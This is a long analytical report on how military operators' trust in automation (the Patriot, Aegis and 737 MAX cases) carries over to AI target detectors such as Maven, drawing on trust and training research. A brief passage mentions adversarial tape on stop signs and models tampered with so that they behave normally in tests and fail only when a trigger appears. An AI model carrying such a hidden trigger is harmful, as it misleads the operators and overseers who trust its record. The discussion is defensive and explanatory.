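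According to the 2006 report, trainees need long practice under an expert who tells them straight away why a decision was good or bad. In many of the Army exercises that Hawley and colleagues observed, crews played through a scenario without close supervision. Adding the 2003 incidents to the scenarios would not be enough, because crews would come to recognise those two situations and respond by routine. Instructors would need to vary the problem so that trainees learn to notice when something does not fit, whatever the cause. One exercise might include a friendly jet whose IFF has failed, the next a false track caused by interference, and another a fault that nobody had mentioned beforehand. Experiments with staged failures test this idea more directly than accident reports can.

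Hawley is cautious about how much training can achieve. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked for help after the shootdowns, describing the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and Hawley writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for such a job.

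The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the system's identifications. It also enabled more people to check an engagement. One proposal was a fire coordination centre at each battalion, which would take the decision to fire away from two people in a van.

An early test of the new centre and revised software in 2006 went badly. Hawley's team observed the test unit's preparation and found that it completed its training events without reaching the required standard of performance. During the test, friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators well enough to use the new software. Better software and an extra layer of checking had not made up for weak training, but the test had too many new elements to show how well either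 would have worked with a properly trained crew.

In 2017 Hawley found that courses were still not substantially longer and that most of the changes were additions to old curricula. Soldiers left hands-on posts before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, crews continued to make the kinds of mistakes seen in 2003, particularly when events did not go as expected. This would make sense if they had learned to handle the known failures without understanding the system well enough to deal with new ones.

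Later evidence supports this. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked as the most harmful, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, the second lowest. Most of the soldiers believed that the Army's constant warnings had stopped them from simply accepting a firing recommendation.

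They may be right, but people who rely too much on a machine find it hard to notice that they do. The warrant officers who specialise in Patriot worried more about automation bias than the others did, though the groups were too small for a proper comparison. The two problems are connected, since an operator who does not know how Patriot classifies tracks will have trouble spotting a classification that makes no sense. Soldiers said they had learned much of what they knew about the system by studying on their own, often while deployed. Drzymala and colleagues found that instructors still taught and tested system operation mainly as a set of procedures, and they recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does.

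### Aegis and the Vincennes

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy used similar machines but that the Army favoured the system's output and the Navy favoured the sailor's judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified people help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and tells crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply.

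Under the same manual, they are to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short. Leaving the decision to people therefore does not ensure caution. A sailor following that rule, with only a minute to decide and no reply from the Tornado, would have reached the same conclusion as the Patriot crew.

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Its crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending before the ship fired.

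Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against automation, the reverse of what happened with Patriot. But they also write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which is different from recognising it and refusing to believe it. So although the Vincennes crew clearly failed to use correct data, it is much less clear that they distrusted Aegis. An operator who distrusts a correct display needs to learn how reliable the system is, while one who misreads it in battle needs practice at reading it under pressure, and crewmates who check.

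The Navy spent more than ten years studying how to train crews after the shootdown. Hawley and colleagues report two of its main conclusions, that Aegis operators should learn to make decisions in situations their drills do not cover and that ships should train whole teams as well as individuals. Hawley gave the Army similar advice after its supposedly opposite error.

### How far the comparison holds

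A more recent Aegis accident doesn't fit this contrast well. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, but no one was killed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" and that the crew mistook them for enemy cruise missiles. Aegis had not identified the jets, so the crew neither accepted a wrong identification nor rejected a correct one.

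U.S. Navy investigators blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and its carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, and the Navy later spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Evidently, a service can favour human judgement and still send people to sea with too little practice in using it.

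The two systems also differ more than the comparison suggests. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. An Aegis crew can switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and automatic firing separately. If Aegis crews do more of the identifying themselves, it may be partly because their system makes it easier to automate only some tasks. A cruiser also has more people to share the work than a Patriot van, and the battery that shot down the Tornado was partly cut off from its own battalion.

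The evidence on training is also uneven. The Army's 2002 guidance was in force shortly before its crews made their mistakes, but the Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote appeared three years after the Vincennes fired, so it cannot establish what that crew had learned.

Stress and expectation could explain much of what these crews had in common. The unit that shot down the Tornado had hit a real missile the day before, and the Vincennes was in a battle. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the Gettysburg's carrier group was under attack by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen. In all three cases, the crew mistook a harmless aircraft for the kind of threat they had reason to expect. Crews made this mistake whether they were trained to trust the system or themselves, so changing how much they trust the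 machine would probably not be enough to prevent it.

Accident reports also leave out the crews who caught an error in time and those who were right to trust the system. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether Army or Navy training produces fewer mistakes. A fairer comparison would test crews with different training on the same simulated tracks, some wrongly identified, using the same displays and time limits.

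## How trust in earlier automation carries over to AI tools

Operators already have some opinion of a new AI tool before they see how accurate it is, and their experience with earlier systems can shape that opinion. A sergeant who has worked on the Patriot missile system, for example, has spent years with software that identifies objects and has probably heard that Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An instructor who knows where an operator's first opinion comes from has a better chance of judging how strong it is and how much practice it will take to change it.

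### Where past experience fits

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* and proposed the most widely used model of these influences, which has three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with personality, age and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, and it has two parts. Initial learned trust forms before the first session, from sources such as experience with similar systems and the new tool's reputation. Dynamic learned trust changes during use, as the operator watches the tool succeed and fail.

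Two analysts might both zoom in on every box a new detector draws, one because she has never liked leaving decisions to machines and the other because his last detector was poor. On this model, a month with a good detector should change his behaviour more than hers.

Past experience with automation belongs mostly under initial learned trust, but some researchers classify it differently. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (2024), a French study of military pilots, Marchand, Maille and colleagues treat age and professional experience as part of dispositional trust. The classification matters for training. If ten years on Patriot have given a sergeant a belief about how often such software is right, evidence about the new tool can correct it. If those years have made the sergeant more trusting in general, instructors may have to work around that instead.

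### How quickly first impressions change

In two experiments on automated driving, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that trust rose steadily over people's first encounters with the system, fell after a malfunction, and then recovered as the drive continued. When the system was more transparent, trust did not fall after a malfunction.

Small faults can also reduce trust. In Muir and Moray's (1996) *Trust in automation. Part II*, people supervised a simulated industrial process, and their trust fell at any sign of incompetence in the automation, even one that did not affect the system's overall performance. If analysts react in the same way, a box drawn slightly to one side of a launcher could make them trust a detector less, even if the label is correct. With a few exceptions, trust in the study changed very little with experience. These results need some caution because FORRT's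 register of replications lists a 2021 attempt to repeat the work that found different patterns. That attempt concerned how trust develops, so it does not show whether another 1996 finding, on how distrust spreads, would hold up.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) has the best measurements of how people's opinion of an AI carries over from one task to the next and then changes. In the study, 240 US adults recruited online worked with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60 percent when planning a day's travel and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten items. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance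 that the AI would be right next time.

Participants' beliefs about the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task rating the AI 10 points higher than another participant did began the next task rating it about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task had no further effect once the analysis included the participant's belief. An instructor who wants to predict the sergeant's first reaction should therefore ask how often the sergeant thinks Patriot is right, which may differ a good deal from Patriot's record.

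Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between the tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since people who know nothing about a tool's performance on a new task can reasonably use its performance on the last one as a guide. Carry-over becomes a problem if it keeps influencing people's estimates after better evidence arrives, and in this experiment it did so for too long. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction after each item, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, prescribes.

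Suppose one analyst expects a new detector to be right 80 percent of the time and another expects 60 percent, and each holds that view as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier labels. Both then check the same ten labels and find seven right. By Bayes' rule, the first analyst should now expect (8 + 7)/20, or 75 percent, and the second (6 + 7)/20, or 65 percent. If each moves only half as far, they end up at 77.5 and 62.5 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15 instead of to 10.

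The participants saw the right answer after every item. Analysts on ordinary duty may wait days to learn whether a label was correct, or never find out, so they would probably correct a first impression even more slowly.

Behaviour can take longer to change than opinion. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021), 42 people watched 30 videos of situations in which a driver may have to take over from an automated car. Some participants began with too much trust in the system and others with too little. The system was right 95, 80 or 70 percent of the time, and both groups quickly adjusted their stated trust to match, but their behaviour still depended on which group they had started in. Watching driving videos is very different from checking targets, but if the pattern holds for analysts, the sergeant's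 years on Patriot could still affect how often he zooms in after his questionnaire answers have come to resemble everyone else's.

### When one failure lowers trust in everything else

Maven shows the output of many models on one map, so an analyst has several models to trust or distrust. If the launcher detector performs badly for a week, the analyst may lose some trust in that detector alone, which researchers call component-specific trust. With system-wide trust, the analyst also loses some trust in the ship detector, even though it has worked properly.

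Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same system or to other systems.

In later experiments, distrust spread further. *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall judgement. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) used eight gauges with one unreliable aid, which was right 70 percent of the time. That aid lowered trust in the others, more so when its errors were false alarms than when they were misses.

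*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes a US Air Force-funded experiment closer to military identification. In it, 161 students supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. Participants could look at a photograph of each vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some participants, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. Those in this group who received no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Others in the group were told each drone's accuracy in advance and got feedback after every response. Their trust ratings matched the drones' real accuracy better, but the inaccurate drone still worsened their performance with the accurate ones.

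Muir and Moray had found that distrust spread between functions of the same aid, but a group in Berlin got a different result. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training later checked the system more often when the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than other students did. In an earlier experiment by the same group, wrong diagnoses in training made people more careful about diagnoses but not about periods when the aid was silent.

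The similarity of the functions probably explains part of the disagreement. Eight gauge monitors all do the same job, as do four drones, but raising an alarm and diagnosing a fault are different jobs that people check in different ways. The Berlin students had also spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand, so they knew what each function was supposed to do. That knowledge may have affected their trust, but there was no comparison group with less practice to test this. Divided attention is a less convincing explanation. Participants in the two-gauge experiment also had to fly, but *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that distrust also spread in a four-gauge version without the second task.

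How a system presents its parts can also affect whether distrust spreads between them, though making them look different may not be enough to stop it. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes an experiment in which distrust spread among four drones even though they differed in colour, size and wing shape. In the paper's own experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart home that controlled the lights in four rooms. The control for one room worked perfectly at first, then became only 60 percent reliable. Students' trust in all four controls changed when a single voice assistant spoke for the whole house, but trust fell only for the faulty room when each room had an assistant with its own name and voice.

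In both groups, though, the students used only the faulty control less. Their ratings of the other rooms could change without affecting their behavior. Maven is more like the house with one voice, because it puts similar boxes from different models on one map. Showing which model drew each box might help analysts distinguish between the models, but an experiment with living-room lights is weak evidence for that.

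Some people generalise a loss of trust more than others. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 others to imagine a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. Trust fell in both the failed device and unrelated equipment. How negatively people felt when automation failed accounted for 21 percent of the variation in this wider loss of trust in the first study and 18 percent in the second. Age, gender, education and familiarity with automated devices did not help to predict it. If soldiers are similar, a unit could not tell from personnel files who was likely to stop trusting a whole platform after one detector failed.

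Distrust of one tool is sometimes a good reason to distrust another. If four drones run the same recognition software, an error by one is some reason to doubt the other three. Fog will degrade two Maven detectors that search the same optical images, one for launchers and one for ships, but it may not affect a radar. An analyst who has seen the launcher detector fail therefore needs to know why. If fog was the cause, the analyst has reason to check the ship detector's boxes too, but there is little reason to distrust the ship detector if the launcher detector never learned to recognise one type of launcher.

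### From one AI tool to another

Newer research suggests that distrust can spread between separate AI systems. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people worked with several algorithms, and poor performance by one made them less willing to use unrelated ones. They also describe work by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. People who saw a human behave the same way did not generalise as strongly to other humans.

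Both results conflict with the 1996 finding that distrust stayed within one system. Perhaps people now think of "AI" as a single kind of thing, while supervisors of a simulated plant in the 1990s did not think of automation that way. If so, an analyst's experience with a chatbot at home could affect how they treat a target detector at work. This extrapolation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it with targeting staff.

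People's general willingness to trust automation also matters. In the three-task experiment, each additional point on a five-point scale of this willingness was associated with an initial estimate of the AI's accuracy that was about 8 points higher. Two soldiers from the same unit, with the same equipment, could therefore start with quite different estimates.

None of these experiments followed people from a system with written rules to one with a learned detector. Marchand and colleagues suggest comparing how people respond to basic automation and to AI, which would at least show whether the label matters. To find out how much a Patriot veteran's trust carries over, researchers would also have to measure that trust before the veteran saw the new tool.

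### French pilots choosing between a soldier and an AI

The study by Marchand and colleagues is valuable because it tested people who do the job. They recruited 37 trainee military pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46, all men. The older group had flown real missions in close air support, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops.

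In each trial, a participant read a description of an enemy target and saw two satellite images of different places. One image came from a joint terminal attack controller, a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone called "IA", the French abbreviation for AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent. The participant had five seconds to choose an image. Everyone completed 64 trials, four for each combination of reliabilities. The researchers had picked pairs in which both images were equally likely to be chosen, so participants had to rely mainly on the source and its stated reliability.

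| Source with the higher stated reliability | Trainees choosing the human | Operational crew choosing the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 89% |
| Neither (equal) | 60% | 71% |
| AI | 37% | 28% |

Both groups mostly followed the more reliable source. When the sources were equally reliable, both groups leaned towards the human, the operational crew more strongly. A result as far from an even split as the crew's would be very unlikely if they had no real preference (p < 0.001). The trainees' preference (p = 0.07) and the difference between the groups (p = 0.08) both fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper's abstract says without qualification that experts preferred the human more, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

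Marchand and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the older crew would favour the AI, based on two earlier studies they cite. In one, 40 people from an air base, with an average age of 36, turned to an automated aid more often as risk increased. In the other, 126 students with an average age of 19 showed no significant preference.

If the stated reliability figures are right, choosing the less reliable source reduces accuracy, but favouring the human when both sources are equally reliable does not. The operational crew chose the AI in 11 percent of trials when the human was more reliable, and the human in 28 percent when the AI was more reliable. For the trainees, the figures were 24 and 37 percent. The operational crew seemed to like the human more than the trainees did, yet they also followed the reliability figures more closely overall, and this difference was statistically significant.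 It would therefore be wrong to describe them as simply averse to AI.

They and the trainees both treated the human and the AI differently. The size of the human's lead did not affect how often participants chose him, but they chose the AI less often when it led by only 20 points than when it led by more. A modest but real advantage for an AI tool might therefore not be enough to change what a pilot does.

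The study cannot show that the automation the crew had used earlier caused any of this. The crew were older than the trainees, had served in squadrons and knew from real missions what such a controller does, so their answers may have reflected trust in a colleague. The "AI" was only a name, a picture and a percentage. Participants never learned whether they had chosen correctly, so the experiment measured trust before use and could not show how that trust would change with use.

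### Why experienced operators can still miss more

Other research suggests that experience can make people rely too much on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found more omission errors among experienced pilots than among inexperienced ones. Experienced French crew, however, tended to favour a human adviser, which seems hard to reconcile with the pilot study.

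The French crew had to choose between two sources that disagreed, whereas a pilot who makes an omission error may not realise that there is anything to decide. For example, the autopilot lets the altitude drift, no warning sounds and the pilot does not check the altimeter. The same person could prefer a soldier's report to a drone's and still have learned, over thousands of uneventful hours, that when there is no alarm the aircraft is usually safe. In terms of the three layers, the preference for the human concerns a new tool with no history, while the habit of not checking comes from learned trust in a familiar one.

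Some evidence suggests that following an aid's wrong advice and missing faults it doesn't report are separate problems. In a study with a small sample, Bahner and colleagues found that students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis were no more likely than others to miss faults it failed to report. A proper test would give the same pilots both a choice between advisers and a long watch over a silent system, but as far as is known, nobody has done this.

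Pilots who say they prefer advice from people may still follow a machine's bad advice. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, 75 percent of pilots using an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Only 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist made that mistake. The pilots had no second adviser, but other cockpit instruments contradicted the automated checklist.

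Experience in a job can also make people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which such suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, but the less experienced ones were more likely to follow the AI. Radiologists with years of practice are better able to judge a mammogram themselves and notice when the AI is wrong. Experience with automation, however, may teach people that they can stop looking. Operators tend to gain both kinds of experience over years of service, so rank or seniority alone is a poor guide to how they will use a new tool.

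### Two operators, one tool

Suppose a headquarters gives the same vehicle detector to an air-defence operator and a drone-video analyst. The operator thinks his old system's identifications were right 95 percent of the time. The analyst has used an early video detector that marked sheds as trucks, and she thinks it was right 55 percent of the time. If their beliefs carried over at the rate in the three-task experiment, this 40-point difference would make their expectations of the new detector differ by 12 to 17 points. That rate comes from civilians who used one assistant for everyday tasks, so we can be more confident that the analyst would expect less of the new detector than we can be about the size of the gap.

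On the first day, he would probably accept more of the boxes than she would, including more of the wrong ones. He might also be more willing to assume that unmarked ground is empty. She is used to searching video by eye and would probably keep doing so. This would help her catch targets the detector misses, but it would slow her down. A few false alarms might confirm her low opinion and make her doubt the tool's other functions, such as following a vehicle between frames.

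The prediction for the air-defence operator could easily be wrong. If he took the Army's warnings about Patriot's recommendations seriously, he may arrive more suspicious than she does. Or he may question every box the detector draws, as the Army taught him to, but still pay little attention to places where it has drawn none.

Before the first session, the instructor can ask two operators to estimate how many of the detector's next 100 boxes will be right and how many of 100 real vehicles it will miss. Both operators then work through the same images, whose contents the unit has already confirmed, while the instructor records what they accept, what they reject and how much unmarked ground they search. Repeating this after a month of practice on identical images would show whether their behaviour had converged along with their estimates. If one still searches far less unmarked ground than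 the other, the difference probably comes from their experience before the training, because both have practised with the same detector on the same images.

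## Which skills carry over from earlier automation

An operator who moves from Patriot to Maven brings skills as well as expectations. Psychologists use the term "transfer of training" for the effect of earlier learning on a new task. Transfer is positive when the earlier learning helps, as when someone who can drive one car soon manages another, and negative when it interferes, as when the same driver reaches for the indicator and turns on the wipers.

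In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two share elements. A driver who switches cars can still judge speed and distance, but may misuse a stalk behind the wheel that looks the same and does something else. Negative transfer, in which earlier practice harms performance on a new task, is most likely when a familiar cue calls for a new response, as the stalk does.

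Without direct tests of which skills carry over, an instructor has to compare the old and new jobs part by part, using evidence from accidents and from experiments with other tasks.

### What the old and new jobs share

Knowledge of vehicles and aircraft should carry over well, because a launcher looks the same whichever software marks it. But some experienced operators may lack this knowledge. A Patriot crew works with symbols, speeds and altitudes, so ten years of that work may teach them very little about how a launcher looks from above. A drone-video analyst is likely to know much more about this. Knowledge of this kind probably also protected the experienced radiologists in the mammogram study.

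The habit of looking for a second source should also carry over, but operators have to relearn which sources are independent. The Tornado's missing IFF reply was not independent evidence, because the software had already used it. On Maven, bounding boxes from two models can look like independent sources even when both models analyzed the same foggy image.

Skill in reading the system's status probably carries over least. Modes, symbols and commands differ between systems, and the officer whose order led to the loss of the Navy F-18 was unprepared for a change made less than two weeks earlier. A Maven analyst needs to know which model drew a box on an image, when the satellite took the image and whether anyone has tested the model in similar weather, rather than which mode a launcher is in. Patriot operators get little practice in asking those questions.

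To override a label well, an operator needs to be willing to disagree with the software and to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. The willingness may carry over, but operators learn to recognize errors from the old system's mistakes, so that skill may not apply to a new one. Even within one system, it can be limited to certain kinds of error. The Berlin students, for instance, were cautious about missed faults but not about the aid's diagnoses.

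Speaking up, asking colleagues and handing over information depend little on the software, so good crew habits should carry over to a new system. But the new system may change what colleagues can see. Maven shows boxes to the whole staff before an analyst has reviewed them, so if an analyst rejects a box without telling anyone, someone else may still be acting on it.

### How rules and learned patterns go wrong

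In a 2026 paper, ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, contrasts learned detectors with Patriot and Aegis, whose if-then rules let engineers trace a mistake. If a learned detector labels a timber truck as a launcher, engineers can test it on hundreds more trucks and count its mistakes, but they generally cannot look up the condition the truck met.

The Patriot system that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 classified targets by traceable rules, which instructors could teach to operators afterwards. Instructors for a detector trained on data have to collect examples of its mistakes instead, and they can never be sure that they have found every kind.

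Many of those mistakes come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. According to ARI, Maven's image models were originally trained on data from American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East. When Russia invaded Ukraine and US staff tried to track refugee movements with Maven, it was of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. A change in landscape, such as snow, does not affect a rule about speed and descent in this way. Rules also fail when conditions differ from what engineers expected, as Patriot's did, but people can read a rule and look for such mismatches.

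A detector used in unfamiliar conditions can keep producing confident labels. ARI argues that operators cannot be relied on to notice this at the time. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises did notice an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, but in an exercise somebody knows where the targets are. When nobody has that knowledge, ARI's view seems closer to the truth.

Enemies can also cause mistakes on purpose. An inflatable launcher may fool both the detector and the analyst, although a heat or radar image might expose it. Other tricks work only on software. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign so that an image-recognition system confidently reads it as a speed-limit sign, while a person still sees a stop sign. An analyst who zooms in has a good chance of catching that kind of error. But if the enemy alters a real launcher so that the detector ignores it, the detector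 draws no box and the analyst has no reason to zoom in.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a worse possibility, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and goes wrong only when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, but no case is known in a targeting system. If it happened in one, months of good experience with the tool would give the operator no warning.

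### What a confidence score measures

An operator used to Patriot's symbols may welcome a percentage beside each label as more precise evidence. Detectors often calculate this percentage by scoring an object against every class they were trained to recognize and converting the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. The usual formula, softmax, gives class i the share e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j), where z_i is the raw score for that class and the sum runs over all classes.

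Suppose a detector has only three classes, launcher, towed gun and radar, and gives a timber truck raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The launcher's share is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 94 percent. If the truck fit all three classes far worse, with raw scores of −2, −5 and −6, the launcher's share would still be 94 percent, because the formula depends only on the gaps between the scores. The figure means that "launcher" fits much better than "towed gun" or "radar", not that the object looks much like a launcher. Some detectors reduce this problem by scoring each class separately or including a class for background, but an unfamiliar object can still get a high score.

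Testing shows how often labels with a given score are right, but only for the mixture of images in the test. Suppose a unit checks 1,000 labels with a score of 90 percent and finds 900 of them correct, which matches the score. Of the 1,000 labels, 900 came from open desert, where 837 were right (93 percent), and 100 came from snowy woods, where 63 were right. If the unit then moves to the woods, more than a third of its labels with a score of 90 percent will be wrong.

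### Sound habits in the wrong place

One lesson of the Tornado shootdown is to wait if there is time, since Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. A Patriot veteran who has learned this will watch a doubtful track and trust its identification more if it stays the same. This makes sense for a moving track because new data arrives every second.

On a single satellite image, a veteran operator's habit of trusting a label more the longer it stays unchanged is misleading. The detector will normally give the same label after an hour as after a second because the image has not changed, so a stable label is not the evidence it was with earlier systems. Waiting helps only if it brings another image or a report from another sensor.

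Lists of known exceptions can mislead too. Hawley gave a similar warning about drilling crews on the 2003 incidents. An analyst who has seen a detector mistake timber trucks for launchers might decide to check only detections near sawmills. But the detector may have a wider weakness, such as confusing any long load on dark ground with a launcher, and might next misidentify a lorry carrying pipes.

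### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX tested the assumption that old skills will cover new automation. It was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, explains that MCAS acted in manual flight when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high.

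Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a procedure they had memorised for older 737s, which includes turning off the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed such assumptions. When Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, it reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor, including a shaking control column and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

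Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, quotes 2013 minutes in which Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification and training. In March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. Boeing also had a 2012 simulator result in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, although federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four.

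Faulty sensors then triggered MCAS on three flights, and none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. On the first, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to stop it. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the cutout switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing this. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

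After that crash, the FAA issued instructions that described the symptoms and told pilots to turn the cutout switches off and leave them off. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

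Three of the four pilots on the two flights that crashed had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. Their habit of correcting the nose with the trim switches was sound, but on this aircraft each correction let MCAS act again five seconds later. They had also learned the cutout procedure on older 737s, but this problem did not look much like the one they had learned it for. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, whereas MCAS moved the trim in bursts of up to ten seconds with pauses between them. The NTSB puts more weight on the other alerts, which distracted the crews and made it harder to choose the right procedure.

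Better training might not have saved either aircraft. Boeing had let MCAS depend on a single sensor, and Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The Phnom Penh Post reports that investigators also found that maintenance crews had missed a sensor fault and that the flight crew had not managed the emergency effectively. Still, knowing the procedure for an old fault was not enough to make pilots recognise a new one.

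Kahn and colleagues advise makers to tell existing users where a new design differs from the old one. Tests also need to be realistic. An army that tests analysts with one false box on an otherwise clean screen would repeat the mistake Boeing made in its simulator tests, which was to simulate a fault without its other effects. Fog that causes a false box, for example, would probably also cause misses, degrade other models and bring questions from the rest of the staff.

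### Type ratings and differences training

Aviation has a formal method for deciding how much of a pilot's training carries over to another aircraft. Pilots of large airliners need a type rating, a qualification for that type of aircraft. Closely related models can share a rating, and pilots then take differences training on whatever has changed. In the United States, a board evaluates new and modified aircraft and sets the minimum training, as the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes. The FAA grades differences from level A, which pilots can cover by reading, to level E, which normally means a separate type rating.

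A notice in the Federal Register (2007) gives examples. The Airbus A320, A330 and A340 handle so similarly that the FAA let pilots count recent flying on one towards the requirement for another. The Boeing 767-400 handles much like other 767s, but its cockpit displays and switch positions differ enough to put it at level D relative to the 767-200.

The MAX went through this process too. The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2016), in force when the agency certified the MAX, covered training for differences between aircraft with the same type certificate. But the process depends on regulators knowing what the differences are. Since the crashes, evaluations of new airliners have had to include pilots of varying experience from American and foreign airlines, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. A board is therefore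 less likely to judge the training by how well experts cope.

An army could similarly list the differences between Maven and an operator's old system, have ordinary operators try both, and require training wherever they struggled. This would work well for displays, commands and approval procedures, which a board can inspect.

The method works much less well for a detector's mistakes. A switch stays in the same place, but retraining can change which objects a detector gets wrong, and even an unchanged detector may perform very differently over snow. Two tools can also have identical screens but quite different weaknesses, so the similarity in handling that earned Airbus pilots their credit would be very weak evidence that skills carry over. Pilots also usually feel at once when an aircraft responds unexpectedly, while analysts seldom get such quick feedback.

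### Losing the ability to work unaided

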